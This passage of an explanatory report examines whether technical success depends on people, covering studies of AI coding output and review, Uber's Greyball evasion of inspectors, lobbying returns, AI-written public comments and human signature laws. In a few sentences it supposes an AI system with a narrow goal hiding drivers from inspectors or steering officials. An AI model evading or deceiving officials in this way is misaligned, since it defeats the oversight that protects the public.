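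O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, rates persuasion and coordination more systematically, as separate skills. Persuasion means getting others to change their minds or behaviour, while coordination means adjusting one's actions to what others do. Trained analysts rate how important each skill is to an occupation on a scale from 1 to 5, and what level of it the job needs on a scale from 0 to 7. Examples guide the level ratings. For persuasion, soliciting donations for a charity is near the bottom of the scale, and changing a jury's opinion in a complex case is near the top. The ratings make occupations easier to compare, but they don't measure how much time workers spend using each skill. An engineer who has to win over a hostile planning committee once a year needs a high level of persuasion but spends very little time using it.

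In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), David Deming measured how much social skill jobs require by averaging their O*NET ratings for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness (awareness of how other people are reacting and why). Between 1980 and 2012, the share of American workers in jobs that required a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points. The share in jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social interaction, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Deming also compared two generations of young workers and found that the labour market rewarded social skills more in the later one.

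Deming explains this by coordination. Suppose two engineers are each better at different parts of a design. If they divide the work, both can do what they're best at, but they then have to explain things to each other and fit the parts together. In Deming's model, social skills make it easier to trade tasks in this way, so people who have them can specialise more. Neither engineer has to change the other's mind. The finding fits a weak form of premise 2, about modelling people, because a good colleague has to know what others can do and what they need. It gives less support to the idea that technical workers succeed by persuading funders and regulators, since Deming's measure combines all four skills.

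### How much a faster technical part can help

Suppose that an engineer spends 60% of a project interacting with people, and that AI makes the other 40% ten times faster. The project used to take 100 days. Interaction still takes 60 days, but the remaining work takes 4 instead of 40, so the project now takes 64 days and is about 1.56 times as fast. In general, if people account for a share $h$ of the time and AI makes everything else $k$ times faster, the speed-up is

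$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k} .$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/h$. With $h = 0.6$, the project can never be more than 1.67 times as fast, even if AI does all the calculation and design instantly. Computer scientists use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can run in parallel.

The limit depends heavily on what counts as interaction. If we leave out formal documents and training, $h$ falls to 0.37 and the limit rises to 2.7. If we instead use the 12% of their time that the Microsoft developers spent on communication and meetings, the limit is more than 8. But if AI speeds up only coding, and coding is 11% of the week, even instant coding makes a developer only 1.12 times as fast, mostly because other technical work still takes as long as before.

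The calculation also assumes that a project needs as much interaction as before and that AI can't speed any of it up. AI can already draft emails, summarise documents and answer questions that used to go to a colleague. If it also halved the time spent on interaction, the 100-day project would take 34 days, making it about 2.9 times as fast. Once the technical part is ten times faster, halving the interaction saves 30 days, while making the technical part instant would save only four more. Better documents or fewer meetings could halve the interaction time without any extra persuasion, but they would still change how the project deals with people.

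### What happened when programmers used AI

Two studies from 2026 measured how much the rest of software development speeds up when coding gets faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers active in the same calendar week a year earlier. They measured output at several stages, including lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (changes submitted for review) and releases (versions packaged for users).

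The table gives the effects about six months after developers adopted two kinds of tool, autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding autonomous agents, which carry out whole tasks alone, brings the combined effect to 180% more commits and 30% more releases. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. The agents could not publish releases themselves, so the 30% includes no separate effect from them, while the 180% does. Without the agents, commits increase by about 140%, still far more than the 30% increase in releases.

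Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces $A$ times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma} .$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly a stage's output responds to what comes in from the stage before, and $\sigma$ is how easily that input can substitute for human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are $\theta \approx 0.75$ and $\sigma \approx 0.25$. Starting from 228% more lines of code and applying the formula at each stage, we get about 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. These are fairly close to the measured effects. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code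 would increase output at the next stage by only 59%.

The engineering calculation is a special case of this formula, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\theta$ as the share of work that AI speeds up. If $\sigma$ were 0.25, the limit would fall from 1.67 to about 1.19. If $\sigma$ were 1 or more, there would be no limit, because enough technical work could make up for any shortage of human effort. The limit therefore depends on how well one kind of work can replace another as well as how people divide their time.

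"Human effort" in this model is mostly the developer's own. It includes checking what the AI wrote, fitting it into the rest of the program and deciding what to build. Even a programmer working alone, with nobody to persuade, has to do all of that. The results are therefore good evidence of a bottleneck after the code is written, but weak evidence that the bottleneck is other people's approval.

One explanation that doesn't rely on human bottlenecks is that much of the extra code is poor. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey of people who use AI coding agents, 49% of the 67 substantive answers about what had lost them time described wrong or low-quality output. Only 18% mentioned having to verify it. The two problems are hard to separate, since someone has to find the mistakes. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), about 80% of engineers said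 they spent less time writing code, and code review was the only task they tended to report spending more time on. That increase was modest, perhaps because engineers don't always think of checking an AI's suggestions as review.

Counting releases could also hide some of the gain. A team that publishes a new version every month can put twice as many features into each one without publishing more often. Demirer and colleagues accept that wordier AI code might inflate the number of lines written, but argue that it can't explain the decline from commits to releases.

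They also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or many may need more time to find users. They may also be competing for a fixed amount of attention, in which case persuasion through marketing could help one app at the expense of others.

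Results from one company look much better at first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The changes also got larger, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, so developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pull requests or working more days.

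AI may not account for all of the doubling. After adjusting for trends that affected everyone at the company in the same month, He and colleagues put the gain at 1.46 times. They describe the company as an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. In its older code, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

The two studies are compatible, because pull requests come in the middle of the process. Demirer and colleagues found that all three kinds of tool together raised pull requests to about 2.5 times their earlier level, more than the company achieved. The doubling that He and colleagues found doesn't show that the later stages kept up, because they didn't measure releases or how much customers used the software.

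The company's reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size.

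The steady rate of reversals suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but it wouldn't reveal undiscovered bugs or code that is hard to maintain. It also doesn't show that human review was unimportant, because most changes still went through it. The company did show that an organisation can relax a check it controls. It could let software approve some of its own code, but the designers of a footbridge can't decide that the regulator will look at only two thirds of their certificates.

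## Lobbying and regulatory strategy in technology firms

A firm that can't skip a regulator's check can still try to persuade the regulator or change the rules. Business scholars call this nonmarket strategy. David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, argued in *The Nonmarket Strategy System* (1995) that forces outside the market differ so much from those inside it that a firm needs a separate system to deal with them. *A Review of the Nonmarket Strategy Literature* (Mellahi et al., 2016) follows Baron in defining nonmarket strategy as a coordinated set of actions a firm takes to try to improve its performance by managing the institutions and society around its market. For example, a footbridge manufacturer might ask the government to allow a new alloy in the national design code.

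Firms usually lobby to protect a business that is already legal. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) use the title phrase for what firms do when they enter a line of business knowing they will have to change the law. American carmakers have long lobbied against fuel-efficiency rules, but their founders didn't set out to repeal laws that made cars illegal. Tesla's founders decided from the beginning to sell electric cars directly to customers, which many states prohibited, so changing the law was part of the business plan.

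Barry and Pollman also point out that such a firm doesn't care whether officials repeal a rule or just stop enforcing it. The same would be true of an outcome-steering planner whose goal was to operate in a certain city, because persuading the council and making the rules unenforceable would both achieve that goal.

### Edison's electric light

Thomas Edison won over a city largely by designing electric lighting for the people who would judge it. Gas had lit major American cities for more than 50 years, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business teaching case *Edison and the Electric Light (A)* notes that he expected resistance from consumers, politicians and the very profitable gas companies. According to Commonplace, he began by studying the gas industry, walking the streets in 1878 and filling hundreds of notebook pages with notes on how people used and metered gas. He also drew up cost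 comparisons that favoured electricity, which his company later used as advertising.

AcaWiki's *When innovations meet institutions* summarises a 2001 paper by Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas on the design of Edison's electric light. The paper starts from a tension between innovation, which brings change, and institutions, which slow it down. Edison eased that tension by making electric light resemble gas light. His lamps were about as bright as a gas jet, although he could have made brighter ones. He buried his wires as gas companies buried their pipes, while telegraph companies used cheaper overhead lines. He also insisted on charging by meter, as gas companies did, and gave his first customers free electricity for months because the meter wasn't ready.

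Some of these choices had engineering advantages too. Burying the wires, for example, kept them from falling on people, but Edison needed the city's permission to dig up the streets. His backers set up the Edison Electric Illuminating Company of New York in December 1880 under the state's gas laws, which already covered companies that laid pipes under streets. That month Edison invited the city's aldermen to his laboratory, showed them his lamps and gave them a lavish dinner. The mayor opposed the franchise, but the aldermen overrode his veto in April 1881, and the first power station opened in September 1882.

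The aldermen saw the lamps working and knew who was paying for their dinner. Edison was less open with the newspapers. Commonplace notes that in 1878 he had only the idea for a working bulb and didn't tell them so.

### How Uber entered cities

Uber, the ride-hailing company, relied much less on fitting in. Most large cities limited the number of taxis and set their fares, so Uber's service was legally doubtful. Barry and Pollman describe how it started operating anyway. In San Francisco, its first city, it reportedly ignored an order to stop. In Paris, it paid its drivers' fines.

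Uber next tried to grow so popular that politicians would lose support by banning it. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, it cut fares by 25% and made up the difference to its drivers. It could then ask its riders for help. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop operating, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them emailed. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone.

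In New York in 2015, Uber fought Mayor Bill de Blasio's plan to cap its growth. It offered free rides to a protest at City Hall, and its supporters sent the city more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which purported to show how long riders would wait under the mayor's plan. The button consistently showed 25 minutes, and the app then directed users to a petition. The city dropped the plan. Officials could learn from the emails that many voters liked the service. The button is harder to defend, because a real forecast would have varied by place and time of day.

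Uber launched in Portland, Oregon, without a permit in December 2014. City officers posed as customers to catch drivers. On 5 December, one officer booked four cars from a concert hall within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. The reason became public only in March 2017, when the New York Times revealed that Uber used a software tool called Greyball to avoid officials.

Uber's Greyball tool let the company ignore or cancel ride requests made near enforcement agencies or from accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers. It could also show these people that no cars were available (Fortune, 2017). The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts over two weeks, 16 of which belonged to officials, and had refused 29 ride requests. Uber's general counsel had approved the tool. When Portland was preparing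 a subpoena, Fortune (2017) reported that Uber acknowledged using Greyball to get around officials but said it was originally meant to prevent fraud and protect drivers.

Emails and petitions, even unwelcome ones, gave officials more to consider, whereas Greyball kept inspectors from finding out what they needed to know. Greyball worked only as long as inspectors didn't realise why they kept failing to get rides.

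It isn't clear that Greyball helped Uber much. Portland sued despite it, and Uber agreed to stop operating on 21 December. The company returned legally in April 2015, when the city began a trial of ride-hailing, and permanent rules followed that December. Uber had also campaigned openly, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition in four hours. Nobody can know what would have happened without Greyball or without the petition, but the open campaign is at least as plausible a reason for the new rules as Greyball is.

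The bureau later compared two kinds of inspection to check whether Uber or its rival Lyft was still evading officers. When officers hailed a car through the app, the company could have sent its best drivers, but at the airport officers could walk up to any waiting car. Drivers failed both kinds of inspection at similar rates and for similar reasons, so the bureau found no sign of evasion after April 2015, though it acknowledged that this wasn't proof. The city obtained more data by subpoena and closed the case in September 2017, according to Willamette Week's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber* (2017). The bureau had also surveyed 60 other agencies. Of the 17 that replied, seven suspected ride-hailing companies of using such software, and four reported evidence of it.

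This strategy is less reliable than famous cases like Uber's can suggest. ResponsibleOhio, another of Barry and Pollman's examples, spent more than $20 million on a failed ballot measure to legalise marijuana and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. Barry and Pollman also argue that regulatory entrepreneurs can sometimes improve the law. Some rules benefit a small industry at the expense of a large public that has little reason to organise, and a firm with many customers can organise them against such rules.

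### What lobbying returns

A 2004 US law let companies bring foreign profits home for one year and deduct 85% of them from their taxable income, which cut the tax on those profits from the usual 35% to 5.25%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, 2009) estimated that companies spent about $283 million lobbying for this provision and saved about $62.5 billion, or roughly $220 for every dollar spent.

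That ratio doesn't show that another dollar of lobbying would have earned another $220. Congress might have passed the holiday anyway, and companies that hadn't lobbied could use it too. Some of the profits would have stayed abroad at the old rate, so the companies would never have paid all the tax they "saved". Choosing a law that passed also leaves out the money other companies spent on bills that failed.

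A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If lobbying costs $C$, a law is worth $B$ to the firms that want it, and lobbying raises the chance of passing it by $\Delta p$, then lobbying pays when

$$\Delta p \times B > C .$$

For the tax holiday, $B/C$ was about 220, so lobbying would have paid for itself if it raised the chance of passage by half a percentage point. Huge savings are therefore compatible with very little influence. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Karam Kang, 2016) modelled lobbying on energy bills in one Congress and similarly found that spending had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but the average return was over 130%.

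Political connections can also help firms that aren't improving their technology. In *Connecting to Power* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti combined Italian records of firms, workers, politicians and patents from 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as connected if it employed a local politician, which is legal in Italy. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to be connected, but much less likely to innovate. Connected firms survived longer and grew faster in employment and revenue, but not in productivity.

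A simple comparison can't show whether employing politicians makes firms grow, because growing firms may find it easier to hire them. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared firms whose politicians were on the winning side of a close election with firms whose politicians were on the losing side. Chance largely decides close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The firms on the winning side grew more, again without becoming more productive. The evidence on innovation is weaker, because large, established firms may innovate less for other reasons and also be more likely to employ a politician.

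### What AI companies spend

US law requires companies to disclose their federal lobbying spending each quarter. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, ahead of Amazon with $4.4 million and Google with $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta was first again a year later, with $5.9 million. These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including privacy and taxes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) gives a figure more specific to AI, reporting that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

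Companies that mainly develop AI spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier.

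These sums are small for such large companies. Meta spent about 0.01% of its revenue on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025. If each additional dollar reliably earned $220, it would be hard to explain why Meta didn't spend far more.

Much more money went into elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his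 wife, Anna. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to that network on condition that none of the money went to elections. Meta has its own super PACs for state politics. *The AI influence network's power players* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had put $45 million into one and was putting $65 million into two others.

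The results were poor. The two networks spent $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. Public First supported him and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The candidate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

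A better win rate wouldn't have shown that the money worked either, because Leading the Future put most of its general-election spending into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. Donors may also support likely winners to gain access to them later, and election results don't measure that access.

### Public comments written by software

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, which gives firms another way to apply pressure. People could fake public support on a large scale even without modern AI. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for the repeal that produced 8.5 million of them. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal used automated software to submit 7.7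 million comments under invented names.

Language models make it easy to word each comment differently. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested this in 2019 by using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme. He submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments. People who tried to tell his comments from human ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

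In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules to phase out gas water heaters and furnaces. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the comments had come through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI help with writing messages, and that a public affairs consultant had taken credit for the campaign. When the regulator's staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written to it. The board voted seven to five to reject the rules. It isn't clear how much of the text AI wrote or whether the comments changed any votes.

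People directed all of these campaigns. Weiss chose the agency and the number of comments, and the consultant worked for opponents of the California rules. The campaigns are evidence that AI can easily imitate public opinion for someone who wants it to, but they are little evidence of whether an AI system would choose to do this to complete its own task.

### From the firm to the engineer

Premise 1 of the argument about AI, that technical success depends on people, is more obviously true of a firm like Uber than of the people who do its technical work. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. That is one for every two members of Congress, but the six companies employ around half a million people. An engineer who makes an app load faster has done the job whether or not the mayor likes the company.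 Like Latour's bench scientist, most engineers can ignore politics because someone else deals with it.

Firms differ in how cleanly they divide this work. *The Organization of Nonmarket Strategy* (2016), which draws on a study of 25 large US firms, found that some have specialist units for nonmarket strategy while others spread it throughout the firm. In its formal model, spreading it out has the greatest advantage when nonmarket strategy matters either very little or a great deal to the business. A firm that depends heavily on regulators may therefore draw its technical staff into dealing with them. Edison did both the technical and the political work himself. Uber needed programmers to build its Greyball software, whatever they understood about its purpose.

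Engineers can also turn to deception when their own work needs a regulator's approval to succeed. One Volkswagen engineer pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping the company cheat on American emissions tests. According to US prosecutors, he and his colleagues had realised that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the limits and appeal to customers. They created software that recognised official tests and reduced a car's emissions only during them.

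Whether an AI system has reason to influence officials therefore depends more on its goal than on whether its job is technical. If it has to increase the number of rides in Portland, it has the same reasons to influence them as the firm does. Even a narrow goal can create such reasons. A system told to reduce the number of drivers who get fined could remind drivers to carry their documents or hide the drivers from inspectors, and either would reduce the number. A company could give the lobbying and the engineering to separate systems, but that protects officials only if the engineering system's score doesn't depend on what officials decide.

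Lobbying isn't always worthwhile, even when there is a reason to influence people. A planner that predicted the South Carolina result would not have spent the $4.8 million. But lobbying pays when $\Delta p \times B > C$, so if AI cuts the cost of a campaign to a tenth, the campaign has to raise the chance of success by only a tenth as much to be worth running.

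## Legal requirements for an accountable human signature

Firms can lobby to change a rule, but while it is in force they may need a particular person's signature. By law, the signatory usually has to know enough to judge the work and be free to refuse it, and is accountable for it afterwards. If a footbridge turns out to be unsafe, the engineer who sealed the drawings can lose money or a licence.

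An AI system can't fill that role at present, because it has no licence to lose and no court can fine it. Signature laws therefore make premise 1 true by statute in the fields they cover, where even flawless work can't succeed without a person. The laws differ a good deal in what that person has to do.

### The engineer's seal

In the United States, engineers may seal work only if they were in "responsible charge" of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes this to mean direct control and personal supervision from conception to completion, so someone who only reviews finished drawings doesn't qualify. In North Carolina, engineers must also be able to answer questions about the decisions behind a design, and the state's transport department warns in training slides that the burden of proof is on them (NCDOT, 2026).

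The state's licensing board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, has applied this rule to AI. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to control the data that goes into an AI system and to be able to reproduce its output without AI. An engineer could easily reproduce the member sizes of a footbridge, but it would be much harder to reproduce a shape that an AI system found by searching through millions of others, even if the engineer could confirm with ordinary calculations that the shape was safe. Read literally, the guideline therefore becomes more restrictive as AI gets better at work that engineers can't do themselves.

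NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an engineer who used AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory look before sealing them. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them. NSPE's ethics board criticised the missing citations and the uploading of the client's data without permission, but accepted the way the engineer had checked the report. It ruled, however, that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the plans.

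Utah's law on seals, which Counsel Stack reproduces, is more flexible about review. Engineers may seal their own work, work by people they supervise, and, after a thorough review, work by another licensed engineer or architect. An AI system has no licence, so an engineer apparently couldn't seal its drawings just by reviewing them thoroughly at the end.

Professional societies have taken the same position. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that AI can't replace a licensed engineer's judgement, and Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) describes responsibility for signing off work as personal and impossible to delegate to a tool.

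### The lawyer's signature

Lawyers may sign documents they didn't write. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer can't delegate that inquiry to a colleague, and good intentions are no defence if a competent lawyer would have checked.

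*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, shows that five signatures can be little better than one. A lawyer with 30 years' experience used ChatGPT to find supporting cases for a brief in a patent dispute. In one request, he told it to play the judge and write an order in his client's favour. The brief contained invented quotations and a case that didn't exist, and some of this material also appeared in a second brief.

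Four other lawyers signed both briefs. Two of them, including the lead lawyer, never looked at either one. The third, the local lawyer, received the drafts on the day they were due and read them, but didn't check the citations because none looked suspicious. The fourth was a junior lawyer whose superiors didn't expect him to question his senior colleague's work. The opposing side found the errors.

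Each of the five assumed that somebody else was responsible for checking the citations, so their chances of checking weren't independent. If they had been, and each lawyer had had an even chance of checking, the chance that nobody would was $0.5^5$, or about 3%. The court found that all five had broken Rule 11. It fined the lawyer who had used ChatGPT $5,000 and the two who hadn't read the briefs $3,000 each, but didn't fine the junior. The fines came to $12,000 for four lawyers, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026), which leaves $1,000 for the local lawyer.

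The Sixth and Seventh Circuits, both federal appeals courts, insisted in spring 2026 that lawyers verify AI-generated work, but they disagreed about how harshly to treat those who don't, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. The Sixth Circuit made two lawyers pay more than $100,000, as Reddick, writing for a law firm, reports. The Tenth Circuit also called it reckless not to confirm that cited cases exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*.

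The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its text, but decided that existing duties were enough. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, it fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations, and Elrod (2026) wrote for the court that the problem was getting worse. The fakes are also harder to spot, because many are now false quotations from real cases.

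Judges can miss fake citations too. The ABA Journal describes a case in which a lawyer put them into a proposed order and the trial judge adopted it.

### Executives and aircraft mechanics

Executives sign for work they could never check in full. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302, now *Corporate responsibility for financial reports* in the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They must also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and certify that they have evaluated them. A separate section makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it is false, and wilful violations carry penalties of up to $5 million and 20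 years in prison.

In practice, executives rely on signatures from their subordinates. According to EY's *Corporate governance in focus* (2026), these "sub-certifications" are now central to how companies comply. They give executives a reason to believe the figures, but can also give them an excuse. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the new law, argued that his subordinates had hidden a huge fraud from him. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

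AI makes this harder if it writes the accounting entries. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, distinguishes using AI to summarise documents for a board meeting from using it to propose entries for the books, where its output becomes part of what the executive certifies. US regulators have not written new rules for this. Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that accounting staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission were considering a set of reminders instead.

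Aircraft mechanics work much closer to what they sign for. Under US rules, a mechanic returns an aircraft to service by signing a record describing the work and adding their certificate number. The mechanic must normally have done that kind of job satisfactorily before, and must have recent experience. On airliners, some critical jobs also need an inspector who didn't do the work. The airline's release then certifies, among other things, that no known condition makes the aircraft unfit to fly.

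In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed general standards for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, so they leave the requirement for a mechanic's signature in place.

### Limits on volume, and the duty to oversee

Even careful reviewers can receive more work than they can handle. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from each lead investigator. One investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and NIH suspected that AI tools had made such numbers possible. NIH also said it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' own ideas. The cap is easier to enforce than this second rule because staff only have to count applications. It protects reviewers'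 time, but it applies regardless of quality and so can exclude good applications.

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

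The overseer isn't usually a signatory, because nobody has to approve each decision. The rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, are stricter. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

None of these requirements applies yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported that the amendment came into force in July 2026.

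### Utah's experiment without a signer

State and federal laws in the US let only licensed professionals prescribe medicines, but Utah can waive its own laws for companies testing AI. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with the company Doctronic. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme to let AI take part legally in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Doctronic's chatbot asks patients about their health, checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and can then renew any of about 190 common drugs for up to 90 days. It can't start new treatments or handle controlled substances.

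The plan is to remove the doctor in stages. At first, physicians review the output for 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal.

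The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, it asked for the programme's immediate suspension, arguing that every refill is a chance to adjust doses and look for side effects. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot rigorously before launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, though outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

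In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually sided with the AI. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious. These figures would look much the same whether the AI was nearly always right or the doctors had come to trust it too readily. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

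In October Utah approved a second pilot, in which AI can issue first prescriptions for acne. Doctors must still review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), although the headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) described the pilot as having no direct human oversight.

Other states are moving in the same direction. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (ABC News, 2025) describes a bill in Congress that would let AI count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the federal drug regulator approved it. If such laws spread, premise 1 will become less true of routine medicine, because the law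 will require one fewer person's approval.

### Signing without reading

The case for removing signatories is stronger if they don't check anything. During the American foreclosure crisis, banks needed sworn statements from employees who had personal knowledge of each borrower's debt. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed around 10,000 such documents a month, which would have left him about a minute for each even if he did nothing else all day. This became known as robo-signing. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. The head of one document company, whose staff had forged signatures on a huge scale, went to prison.

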